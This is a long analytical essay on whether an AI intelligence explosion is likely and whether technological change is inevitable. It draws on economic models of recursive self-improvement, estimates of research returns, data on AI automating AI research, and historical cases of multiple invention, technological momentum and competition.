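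Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, separate these two kinds of feedback. They define a *self-sustaining acceleration* as one in which AI progress would speed up without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute. They then add economic loops, in which more capable AI raises output or a company's revenue, and the money pays for more compute and data. They think such effects are already under way within individual companies, and cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue grows about threefold a year. But they note that outside investors still provide most of what AI companies spend. That spending therefore currently depends largely on what investors expect AI to earn later.

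Economists have found the same dependence in models of the whole economy. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model an economy in which production generates data, and data lets machines take over more tasks. With a fixed stock of capital, automation may start quickly but is always slow in the long run, and people keep a slowly shrinking share of the tasks. When the economy can save and build more capital, the same feedback makes growth explode in finite time.

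Reinvestment needs savings, and some of those savings come from workers' wages. Automation could reduce those wages, and with them the savings that pay for further automation. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) defines "breakaway" as the point at which the income from machines and AI labour generates enough savings to pay for continued automation. Breakaway depends on who receives that income and how much they save, as well as on what the machines can do. In the paper's model, automation can strengthen breakaway even while it lowers total output, if it moves enough income to the owners of machines.

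Investment looks automatic in these models because the modeller fixes saving behaviour in advance. The result would change if a government taxed the owners' income heavily or if the owners preferred to spend it.

### The time around the loop

The equation also treats progress as continuous, as if every small improvement immediately helped to find the next. But developers have to design, train and test a better model before it can work on its successor. Ord calls the length of one round of improvement the *generation time* and shows that an asymptote is impossible unless this time shrinks towards zero.

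If every round of improvement takes at least a month, at most twelve rounds fit into a year. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite at the end of the year, however large the improvements are. An asymptote therefore requires the rounds to get shorter, and to do so fast enough. If successive rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is no asymptote. If each round takes half as long as the one before, the total time is finite, so even a fixed improvement per round produces an asymptote.

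Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. A successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades to develop, and a better way of training a model takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but such changes affect only a small part of what makes it good at research, and Ord expects the gains to run out if nothing else improves. He finds it plausible that growth will instead speed up as machines replace people in the loop, settle at a much faster exponential rate once the generation time stops falling, and finally level off as capability nears a ceiling.

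Li and colleagues reach a similar result in a different way. They assume a fixed delay between making an improvement and using it in research, and show that any such delay, however short, prevents an asymptote in their model. Part of this delay is a matter of choice. For example, a rule requiring three months of testing before a new model is used to build the next would, if developers followed it, set a minimum delay.

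But this offers much less protection than it seems to. With the exponents that Li and colleagues use, the logarithm of A in the long run is multiplied by about 1.39 during each delay, or by about 3.7 each year if the delay is three months. Once growth has settled into this pattern, efficiency could go from 10,000 times its starting level to about a million billion times within one year. Ord points out that even if AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, society would face a decade of progress every year. That might well be too fast for people to follow, which is enough for a singularity in the broad sense.

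### Estimates of r

Most researchers who estimate the returns exponent define it as λ/β instead of 1 + λ − β. The two versions give different numbers, but both are above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, based on past progress in three areas of AI research. Their central values for λ/β range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if r stayed in that range after AI had taken over all AI research and nothing else held progress back.

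These values warrant caution because they depend on an estimate of λ that may be too high. Li and colleagues give the central estimates behind this analysis as λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling research labour makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord takes λ to be at most 1, because researchers get in one another's way. If λ were 1 and β unchanged, r would be almost exactly 1, and the explosion would disappear.

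In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to treating AI researchers as interchangeable units, which in the standard equation means that enough first-year students could replace a leading scientist. Tadepalli separates efficiency (how much work a unit of compute does on tasks that AI can already perform) from capability (the share of research tasks that AI can perform). If only efficiency improves, people remain the bottleneck on the other tasks, and if only capability improves, the same compute is spread thinly over more tasks. With fixed compute, an intelligence explosion requires returns above 1 on both.

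He estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but the 95% interval for efficiency runs from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations, ranging from none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. The model includes the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute they need for training and experiments, and a shortage of the latter could prevent an explosion that the simulations count.

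If r is just above 1, the date of the asymptote is very uncertain even if the asymptote itself is certain. In the formula for t*, with A₀ = 1 and k = 0.5, an r of 1.07 puts the asymptote about 29 years away, and an r of 1.01 puts it 200 years away. Li and colleagues prove a stronger version of this. In their model, if the possible values of r lie above 1 but come arbitrarily close to it, the explosion is certain but the average waiting time can be infinite, so people could infer almost nothing about their own future from knowing that the explosion is inevitable.

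### Whether the loop sustains itself today

The estimates by Ho and Whitfill concern a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough with the AI of 2026.

The calculation measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Past data suggest that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient raises the index by about 6.5 points. Efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year, so the calculation assumes that 2.7 times the research effort eventually yields 2.7 times the efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, the 6.5-point gain must in turn multiply research effort by 2.7, which requires an increase of about 15% per point.

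They compare this with recent experience. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, the index score of Anthropic's models rose by 16 points. Anthropic's staff estimated that its AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high. A twofold gain, the top of the range in another survey of technical workers, would give about 4% per point.

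The threshold is less certain. The same paper includes an estimate that algorithms become ten times more efficient each year, instead of three. Using that estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, so 9% is enough. The gain per point is also probably rising, since recent models have helped researchers much more than early ones. Two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

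The best available calculation suggests that, for now, AI progress still needs growing inputs from outside. People are choosing to pay for rapid growth in those inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's stock of AI chips increases 3.3-fold a year and that the staff of leading AI companies has been doubling or tripling annually.

### How much AI research AI does

AI companies' published figures show rapid growth in their own automation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff copying short pieces of code from chatbots in 2023 to 2025, and agents writing and editing whole files from 2025. According to Chan and colleagues, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) puts that share above 90% by November and reports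 that AI "leads" 26% of Anthropic's research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. At OpenAI, agents worked 3.1 days for every human working day in mid-August and 5.7 by November.

None of these numbers measures r, or even how much faster research has become. Writing code is only one part of research. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes 40% of a researcher's time. If AI did all of it instantly, research as a whole would go about 1.7 times as fast, because the other 60% would take as long as before. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that its AI's working sessions consist of "around 80% idly waiting for human input". This shows that people are still a bottleneck, and how much a company could gain by taking them out of the process.

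Results are better evidence of an explosion than activity is. Pistillo and colleagues cite a METR finding that Anthropic has been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, and that its internal AI systems are likely contributing. This is a substantial change, but it could be a one-off gain, and an explosion requires each gain to produce a larger one.

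METR tested what AI agents can do by themselves using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had already made training 33 times faster, and that each further one-percent gain took people about 16 hours of work. METR gave six AI models the optimized program and up to $10,000 of compute, and they made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) responds to the common remark that AI takes only the low-hanging fruit by comparing such agents to a robot that helps pick apples. A better robot reaches higher branches, but after each harvest the gains stop until someone builds the next robot.

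### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the case for an explosion needs growth to keep accelerating for a long time, and that nobody has provided strong enough evidence that it will. He gives several reasons to expect the opposite: ideas get harder to find, some part of the process that can't be sped up becomes a bottleneck, and physical limits eventually apply. He also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear improvement in performance, for instance in chess.

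The argument about chess is the weakest of these because it depends on the scale used to measure playing strength. Strength is usually given in Elo points, and Ord explains that an Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of the odds of winning. A program that gains the same number of points every year is therefore improving linearly in Elo but exponentially in its odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale is the true one, and claims that AI is improving exponentially have the same problem.

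The equation already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, through β, so this is no objection to it. The dispute is over whether λ is larger than β, which the evidence above doesn't settle. Physical limits also don't rule out an explosion that eventually stops. Ord notes that a hyperbola may fit only a short period and still describe a very large rise in capability.

Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. AI researchers have to run experiments, which use compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If small experiments are informative enough, such an explosion may be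 possible. They consider the evidence mixed.

Evidence also suggests that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in very large training runs. In the extreme case, better algorithms are useless until someone buys the compute to exploit them, and progress stops when investment stops. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found such algorithms because compute was growing rapidly and they were looking for ways to use it. With less compute, they might have looked for methods that need less. If so, even the apparent technical facts about AI partly reflect what people have invested in.

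### "AI as Normal Technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question a later step in the argument. They distinguish between new AI methods, products based on them, and the spread of those products through the economy, which depends on how fast people and organizations can change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have very large effects too, but over decades, and they explicitly reject technological determinism. They also doubt that more research means proportionally more progress. The number of AI papers has grown exponentially, but researchers tend to crowd around the same popular ideas.

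Evidence from the economy so far gives them some support. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Their model also allows for a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI rapidly improves at AI research and other work that is easy to check, while most of the economy changes slowly.

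An intelligence explosion could, however, begin before the wider economy adopts AI. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can use an improved system in its own research almost immediately. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories before they gained from electric motors, but AI companies are the first users of the systems they make. Faster progress in only a few fields could also have wide effects if one of them were computer hacking. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to doubt that everything will change at once, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI research will speed up.

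Adoption affects research through money. If businesses take up AI slowly, revenue grows slowly, and investors eventually pay for less compute. Cunningham and colleagues expect even minor obstacles to deployment to slow further growth if progress still depends on compute. The supply of compute can also fail, and they cite a report that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

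## Do inventions arrive in a fixed order?

In the growth equations, ideas are a stock that researchers use up quickly or slowly, and it makes no difference which idea comes next. Some writers make the stronger claim that each technology depends on earlier ones, and that any society that keeps inventing will develop them in much the same order. If so, people might delay self-improving machines but would eventually build them.

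### One avenue of advance

The economist Robert Heilbroner made the best-known case for a fixed order in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), which argued that technology follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance". In his view, the steam mill came after the hand mill because it was the next stage, and no society could reach hydroelectric power before it had mastered steam. He gave three reasons, which he said fell short of proof: inventors often invent the same thing at the same time, technology rarely leaps ahead (nobody in 1700 tried to extract power from the atom), and scientists can predict in general terms what technology will be able to do in 25 or even 50 years.

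Heilbroner's explanation is more convincing than this evidence. People can't build a machine until they have the necessary knowledge and manufacturing ability. A useful steam engine requires some knowledge of steam, as well as large, accurately shaped iron cylinders, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton had great trouble fitting the piston to the cylinder. Other industries must also be able to supply the parts, which takes specialized firms and a lot of accumulated capital.

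Prerequisites like these rule out many sequences, but they rarely leave only one. Suppose invention B requires A, D requires C, and there are no other links. Of the 24 possible orders for the four inventions, six meet both requirements. Heilbroner's own example is open to this objection. The hydroelectric plants of the 1880s needed generators and good metalworking, which had developed partly around steam engines, but water drove their turbines. A society with plenty of rivers and no coal might have built hydroelectric plants after using much less steam power.

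Heilbroner also listed social conditions that a fixed order of invention doesn't explain. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam engine in antiquity, long before anyone used one to run a mill. Manufacturers in France and England tried interchangeable parts before the Americans did, but the method succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. Heilbroner therefore recommended "soft determinism", a term he took from the psychologist William James, to describe the influence of machines on society. Soft determinists think that technology is one of several powerful causes of social change and that society also acts on technology, whereas hard determinists think that technology drives social change more or less by itself.

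In *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith, 1994), a collection that also reprinted Heilbroner's essay, the political scientist Bruce Bimber separated three meanings of "determinism". In the *nomological* sense, the laws of nature and the present state of technology fix what comes next, whatever people want. In the *normative* sense, technology seems to run by itself because people have come to judge everything by efficiency and output. In the sense of *unintended consequences*, technology has effects that nobody foresaw or chose. Bimber thought that only the nomological sense should be called determinism. In the normative sense, the real cause is what people value, which could change.

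Heilbroner starts with a nomological claim and ends close to a normative one. He concludes that technological determinism is "peculiarly a problem of a certain historic epoch", in which capitalism, or a socialism devoted to output, has set technical change loose before anyone has built strong public control over it. Markets decided which inventions spread, so technology seemed to its users like an impersonal force. Heilbroner argued that technology advances along a single avenue, but he partly blamed an economic system for the feeling that nobody can stop it.

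### Inventions made more than once

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently at about the same time. According to Kelly, the cases run from 1420 to 1901 and include five claimants to the steamboat. At least six men claimed to have applied electric power to railways, and Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railway was not inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. They held that inventions become inevitable once the preconditions exist, but that nobody can know those preconditions in advance, so they were less confident about prediction than Heilbroner.

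The sociologist Robert Merton collected more than 260 such cases. He regarded independent discovery by several people as the normal pattern, and thought that when only one person made a discovery, others had been working towards it but had not yet finished. The historian Brooke explains that Merton based this view partly on how scientists behave, since they would hardly worry so much about being first if they had no rivals. Their worry is reasonable evidence that rivals are common. But the theory allows almost no counterexamples, because discoveries made by one person also count in its favour.

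The process for making aluminium is one of the clearest cases of simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently dissolved aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and separated the metal with an electric current. The method takes a great deal of electricity, which had become affordable only after engineers developed powerful generators in the preceding years. The potential reward was also large because aluminium was still expensive. Hall's chemistry teacher is said to have told his students that whoever found a cheap way to make it would earn a fortune.

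Lists of famous simultaneous inventions can't show how common such cases are. For *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter (2025) therefore started with about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 and looked for other people who had worked on each. He counted an earlier description only if the device could plausibly have worked, and he tried to exclude copies, such as Thomas Hancock's vulcanized rubber, because Hancock had examined a sample of Charles Goodyear's. He found some kind of parallel effort in 105 cases (55%) and more than one success or near-success in 72 (38%). The rates hardly differed between electrical, chemical and mechanical inventions.

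Independent discovery is far less common among ordinary research results. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies in which about 2 to 3% of scientific papers were independently duplicated. Disputes at the US patent office over who invented something first affected about 0.02% of patents. If the chance that somebody else publishes an idea stays at 2 to 3% a year, the chance that nobody does within twenty years is 54 to 67%. At 10% a year, it is 12%.

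The two results are compatible, because important problems attract more people. In structural biology, where scientists work out the shapes of proteins, the most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy concludes that losing any one person is unlikely to change the main lines of science and technology, but could change the details. The ideas that depend most on one person are those that turn out to be important but didn't look it beforehand. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the legal scholar Lemley similarly finds that nearly all significant technologies had several inventors, and that the exceptions often came from accidents or mistakes in the laboratory.

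On this evidence, the world is unlikely to overlook self-improving machines. I. J. Good described their importance in 1965, and many well-funded groups are now trying to invent them.

### Civilizations and scientists in isolation

Inventors in nineteenth-century Europe and America read many of the same journals, so the similarities between their inventions may reflect a shared education. Societies that had no contact with each other are a better test of whether inventions arrive in a fixed order. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, use such societies to argue that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever it chooses. The three founded Mechanize, which works on automating labour, and their essay ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs there. They point out that when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in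 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated fields, cities laid out in grids, monumental stone buildings, dyed cotton cloth, tax officials and professional armies.

The similarities are striking, but not all of them are independent inventions. Barnett and colleagues include the concept of zero, which reached the Spanish from India through the Arabic-speaking world. The Old World and the Americas also matched much more closely in which technologies appeared than in their order. People in the Old World smelted copper well over a thousand years before anyone wrote, whereas people in Mexico and Central America had writing and large cities centuries before they worked metal. The Incas governed millions of people with records on knotted cords and no wheeled vehicles. Mexican potters put wheels on small clay figures, so the idea was available,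 but there were no horses or oxen to pull a cart.

Farming seems to lead to cities, and cities to some way of keeping accounts. The order of more specific inventions depended on local animals, materials and needs.

Even scientific communities that start with the same knowledge diverge in their research when they lose contact. During the First World War, scientists on each side received the other side's journals more than a year late, if at all. Clancy describes a study that found the titles of the two sides' papers grew less similar with each year of the war. In the Soviet Union, the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold developed fields that few Americans worked in. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis found that Soviet colleagues had done a lot of work on the kind of problem he had been unable to solve for twenty years. It is less clear that the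 separation made a large difference to mathematics as a whole, perhaps because the most important results crossed the border or were also discovered by someone else.

### How many duplicates chance would produce

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price offered a simple model of multiple discovery in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). Imagine a thousand ripe apples on a tree and a thousand blindfolded people who each reach for one at random. Some apples will have several hands on them, and many will have none. If each invention receives μ successful attempts on average, and the attempts fall at random, the share of inventions that exactly k people make is

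P(k) = μᵏ e^(−μ) / k!

| Average successes per invention (μ) | Nobody makes it | One person makes it | Two or more make it | Multiples as a share of inventions that exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 69% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

Suppose the number of people who independently make each possible invention follows a Poisson distribution with an average of one. More than a quarter of possible inventions would then have two or more inventors, even though 37% would never be made and none was bound to happen. A long list of duplicate inventions therefore doesn't prove that inventions are inevitable.

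The model also gives a rough estimate of the share of inventions that people miss. In the formula, the ratio of triple to double discoveries is μ/3. Merton's collection contains 179 doubles and 51 triples, which gives a μ of about 0.85 and suggests that people missed 43%. If 38% of existing inventions had more than one successful inventor, as in Potter's sample, μ is about 0.9 and people missed 41%. His wider count of 55%, which includes descriptions and failed efforts, raises μ to about 1.4 and lowers the share missed to 24%.

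These percentages are more illustrations than measurements, because attempts aren't spread randomly across problems. With a μ of 0.85, Merton's collection should contain less than one discovery made by six people, but it contains eight. Evidently some problems attract many people while others attract none. Publication also hides rivals, because most people stop working on a problem once they hear of a solution. *busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011), a post on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog, includes this effect in a similar model of mathematical proofs, where the number of duplicates depends on both how fast news travels and how many people work independently.

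An invention that everyone misses at first may still be made later. If each decade brings an average of one successful attempt at each invention, 37% of inventions are still missing after ten years, but only 5% after thirty. As long as people keep trying, chance then affects when an invention is made much more than whether it is made.

The number of people who attempt an invention depends partly on social and economic conditions. Merton (1963) himself, in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, considered discoveries inevitable only once the necessary knowledge and tools had accumulated and enough investigators were paying attention to the problem, whether because of social needs or developments within science. Potter mentions more than 30 attempts to build a mechanical reaper in England and Scotland between 1786 and 1831, when farmers had much to gain from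 one. A prize, a war or a profitable market can move an invention from the second row of the table to the fourth by drawing more people to it, without any change in the underlying science.

### Inventions that came late

According to Barnett and colleagues, technologies routinely emerge soon after they become possible. For example, they estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022. But when that computing power became available depended partly on the market, since chipmakers had long sold similar processors for video games.

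Other inventions took far longer. Weavers had used looms for thousands of years before John Kay patented the flying shuttle in 1733, which let one person weave wide cloth by pulling a cord. It needed little more than wood and string. The maser, a device that amplifies microwaves and led to the laser, also came late. Potter, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, says its scientific and technical predecessors were in place for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them. He thinks such waits may be common. Nobody can say how common they are, because a list of late inventions leaves out the ones that people could make today but haven't thought of.

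The same invention can have very different consequences when it appears in different places. Around 1040 the Chinese craftsman Bi Sheng made movable type from baked clay, about four centuries before Johannes Gutenberg printed with metal type in Mainz. Chinese printers nevertheless went on carving whole pages into wooden blocks until the nineteenth century. To use movable type, they had to make, store and find thousands of different characters. Carving blocks avoided this work, and printers could keep a block and print more copies as customers asked for them. European printers needed only a few dozen letters and signs to set a whole book.

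Movable type appeared in both China and Europe, which fits the idea of a fixed technology tree. But the tree doesn't explain why movable type transformed publishing in Europe and remained a minority method in China. Chinese printers used it less because it was usually no better than their existing methods for their language and customers.

### Bicycles and machine tools

Sociologists who study the social shaping of technology ask who decides what "better" means. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used the bicycle as their main example in a 1984 article. In the 1870s many bicycles had a huge front wheel, because the pedals turned that wheel directly and a larger one went farther with each turn. Athletic young men liked these machines for their speed and even their danger. Many women and older men thought them unsafe, and long skirts made them nearly impossible to ride. Pinch and Bijker use the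 term *interpretive flexibility* to describe how the same object was a success for one group and a failure for another.

John Dunlop introduced his air-filled tyre in 1888 to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists didn't think they had a vibration problem, and many of them found the tyre ridiculous. Then riders with air tyres began to win races. For racing cyclists the tyre now solved a different problem, how to go faster, and opposition faded. Pinch and Bijker call the end of such a dispute *closure*. By the late 1890s the low bicycle with two equal wheels, a chain and air tyres had become standard.

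This history supports social shaping less than it first seems to. Users decided which problems mattered, and for some years their disagreement kept several designs in use. But a chain let a bicycle with a small wheel go as far per turn of the pedals as one with a large wheel, and the new bicycle was safer and faster. Once it existed, almost every group in almost every country preferred it. The path and the date could have been different, but the final design owed much to mechanics, and racing settled which tyres it used.

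*Forces of Production* (1984), David Noble's history of automatic machine tools, describes a case in which the winning design was less clearly the best for everyone. After the Second World War, American engineers had two ways to make a lathe or milling machine run by itself. With *record-playback*, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while a tape recorded the movements, and the machine then repeated them. With *numerical control*, engineers in an office calculated the movements from a drawing and put them on a tape as numbers. General Electric built a working record-playback system in the 1940s, but industry adopted numerical control.

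Noble attributes this largely to power. Managers wanted to move decisions from the shop floor, where machinists had strong unions, to the office. The US Air Force paid for the development of numerical control at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and then bought machines for its contractors. The early equipment was complicated, and small workshops could rarely afford it.

There was also a technical reason. The Air Force wanted aircraft parts with curved surfaces that a machinist could hardly cut by hand, and a recording can't contain movements that nobody was able to make. This limitation mattered much less for simpler parts, and factories later used the rejected principle successfully when they taught painting robots by guiding their arms through the job. Noble's case is strong evidence that the form of a technology can be contingent, but weak evidence that automation itself was.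 It also complicates any explanation based on market competition, because the decisive early customer was a military service that could ignore ordinary costs.

### Technological momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes took a position between determinism and social shaping. In his view, society has the most influence over a technical system while it is young. As the system grows, factories, trained staff, investors and regulations come to depend on it, which gives it *momentum* and makes it harder to redirect.

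His example was a branch of the German chemical industry. Before the First World War, BASF learned to make ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen at high pressure, and during the war it greatly expanded production. After the war it had less need for its huge plants and its many engineers with rare skills, so the engineers turned to other products they could make at high pressure, first methanol and then petrol from coal. The petrol cost far more than imported fuel. By 1933 the company, now part of IG Farben, had invested so much that it accepted a contract in which the Nazi government guaranteed the petrol's price. Germany kept making petrol from coal because earlier investments had made it expensive to stop, not because any law of chemistry required it.

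Momentum affects which inventions people look for as well as what happens to existing ones. *How Did The Heroic Inventors Do It?*, in Invention & Technology, contrasts independent inventors like Thomas Edison, who worked in many fields and disrupted established businesses, with the large industrial laboratories of the twentieth century, whose parent companies tied them to existing lines of development.

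Hughes's view suggests that inevitability can depend on timing. A choice may be realistic for a few years and then become too expensive for anyone to make, even though the laws of nature haven't changed. Someone who first encounters a technological system late in its development could easily mistake its momentum for the logic of technology. Hughes thought that a large enough shock, or a determined effort from several sides, could still redirect a mature system. The political scientist Allan Dafoe also tries to reconcile determinism with social shaping, but he does so by adding competition between groups.

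### The technological completion conjecture

Nick Bostrom has proposed a form of determinism that does not require a fixed order. His *technological completion conjecture*, from a 2009 essay on the future of humanity, holds that if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. It doesn't specify when they will obtain a capability or which technology will provide it. The Mexican cities without metal tools and the late arrival of the flying shuttle are no evidence against the conjecture, because it would be false only if people kept inventing forever and still never obtained some important capability that was possible.

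Price's model helps show how much depends on the condition. If M is the average number of successful attempts an invention will receive over all future time, the chance that nobody ever makes it is e^(−M). With steady effort, M grows without limit and the chance falls to zero. But suppose an invention receives an average of one successful attempt in the first decade, and effort then halves every decade. Effort never quite reaches zero, but M adds up to only 2, and the chance that the invention never appears is about 14%. M depends on effort on that particular capability, which could fade while other research flourished.

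For superintelligence, the conjecture also assumes that the machine is physically possible and that humanity survives long enough to build it. The remaining condition is that people keep working on it. People have lost interest in some technologies, and governments have forbidden others. Whether they could realistically let work on superintelligence fade depends on what a company or country would lose by stopping while its rivals continued.

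## Competition as the cause of inevitability

People can be free to refuse a technology and still end up living with it, if everyone who refuses it loses customers, territory or independence to someone who adopts it. Vinge applied this argument, which predates computers, to the singularity.

### Marx and Land

Karl Marx described the mechanism with a calculation in the first volume of *Capital* (1867). A worker earns 60 pence for a twelve-hour day, in which he makes 12 articles. The materials for each article cost 6 pence, and each article sells for 12 pence. One manufacturer then finds a way for a worker to make 24 in the same time. To sell them all, he cuts the price to 10 pence, and he still makes a larger profit than before. His rivals have to copy him, and the price falls to 9 pence. The profits below follow from these figures.

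| Per worker per day, in pence | Old method, price 12 | New method, price 10 | New method, price 9 | Old method, price 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 144 | 240 | 216 | 108 |
| Materials | 72 | 144 | 144 | 72 |
| Wages | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Profit | 12 | 36 | 12 | −24 |

The manufacturer's profit triples and then returns to where it started, but a rival who kept the old method would now lose money. Marx wrote that under competition, each capitalist faces "external coercive laws", and that the individual's good or ill will makes no difference. But he expected capitalism to end, and these laws with it.

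The British philosopher Nick Land drew a more extreme conclusion. His 1994 essay *Meltdown* describes the Earth as captured by a "technocapital singularity", a phrase that effective accelerationists later took up. In Land's view, capital and machine intelligence are one process, in which profits pay for better machines, which bring in more profits. He sees people only as material that this process uses until it can do without them.

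The feedback between profit and machines exists, and the exponent s represents it in the growth equations. But it doesn't make capital and intelligence identical. Investors also put money into real estate, brands and monopolies, which can pay well without making any machine more capable. Armies and planned economies have built computers without seeking a profit. Nick Land's claim is also hard to test, because he offers no way to measure the process or to tell whether it has slowed.

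### Dafoe's theory

Allan Dafoe turned the general idea into a theory in 2015. He calls it *military–economic adaptationism*. Economic and military competition, he argues, keeps the development of *sociotechnical systems* (technologies together with the skills, organizations and rules that people use to run them) on a narrow range of paths. The argument depends on three conditions:

1. Groups differ in their technology and institutions, and some combinations produce more wealth or military power than others.
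2. The groups compete so intensely that weaker ones lose land, people or independence, or have good reason to fear it.
3. Successful combinations last and spread, because the groups that have them grow, conquer their neighbours or find imitators.

If these conditions hold, the theory implies that the surviving systems become more powerful over long periods, even if nobody wants that result and people in every group care more about something else. It also implies that harmful systems can spread. Early farmers were often shorter and less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed far more people on the same land, so farmers came to outnumber everyone else. Determinism is a matter of degree under this theory, because people have more freedom to choose where competition is weak and lose it when competition returns.

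How long groups without a new technology can hold out depends on the size of the advantage it gives. Suppose 1% of the world's population belongs to groups that have the technology, and these groups grow faster than the rest. The ratio of adopters to others starts at 1 to 99 and grows exponentially at the difference between the two growth rates. The adopters become half the population in about 4,600 years if the difference is 0.1% a year, 460 years if it is 1%, and 46 years if it is 10%. Imitation can shorten these times greatly, since a government that sees its neighbour pulling ahead can adopt the technology without waiting for its own country to shrink. Still, people may have centuries to decide about a technology that offers only a small advantage.

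Dafoe argues that determinism and social shaping can both be right because they apply under different conditions, the most important being scale. In the case of automatic machine tools, Noble studied a few companies over a few decades and found managers, unions and the Air Force deciding between two designs. A historian who compared all industrial countries over two centuries would find that they all automated metal cutting. Competition between countries strongly affected whether a country could keep cutting every part by hand, but had little effect on which kind of tape its lathes used.

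Dafoe regards both his own theory and social-shaping theories as special cases of a broader theory, *sociotechnical selectionism*. Racing cyclists, for instance, selected a technology when they adopted the air-filled tyre, though they did it to win races rather than to defend a country.

A theory this broad can become untestable. If we call a technology advantageous simply because it spread, no evidence could show that an advantageous technology failed to spread. To test the theory, we have to measure competition separately and check whether technology spreads faster when there is more competition.

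### Japan with and without rivals

Dafoe's own example is Japan, where the intensity of competition changed twice. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns there in 1543, when dozens of Japanese lords were at war with one another. Within a few decades, local smiths were making guns in large numbers. After the Tokugawa family defeated its rivals in 1600 and 1615, it had more to fear from armed subjects than from foreign armies. Its government, the shogunate, brought gunsmiths under its control and forbade the building of large ships. It expelled the Portuguese in the 1630s and soon confined Dutch traders to an artificial island at Nagasaki.

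Japan then had two centuries with hardly any war. Farmers and hunters still used firearms, so the popular story that the Japanese gave up the gun is exaggerated, but gunsmiths had little reason to improve their designs. When Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four American warships in July 1853 to demand trade, Japanese soldiers still had matchlocks, which European armies had abandoned around 1700.

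The shogunate lifted its ban on large ships that same year. In 1868 its opponents overthrew it, and the new Meiji government set out to make Japan rich and militarily strong. It opened a railway in 1872, introduced conscription in 1873 and abolished the privileges of the samurai, the hereditary warrior class. Japan defeated Russia in war in 1905.

All three of Dafoe's implications fit this history. Japanese rulers could put stability ahead of military power while nobody threatened them, but not after foreign warships appeared. But one country's history can't establish that competition was enough by itself. Britain had defeated China in the Opium War of 1839 to 1842, over a decade before Perry reached Japan, yet China modernized much more slowly. The threat made reform urgent in both countries, but it didn't determine whether their governments would carry it out.

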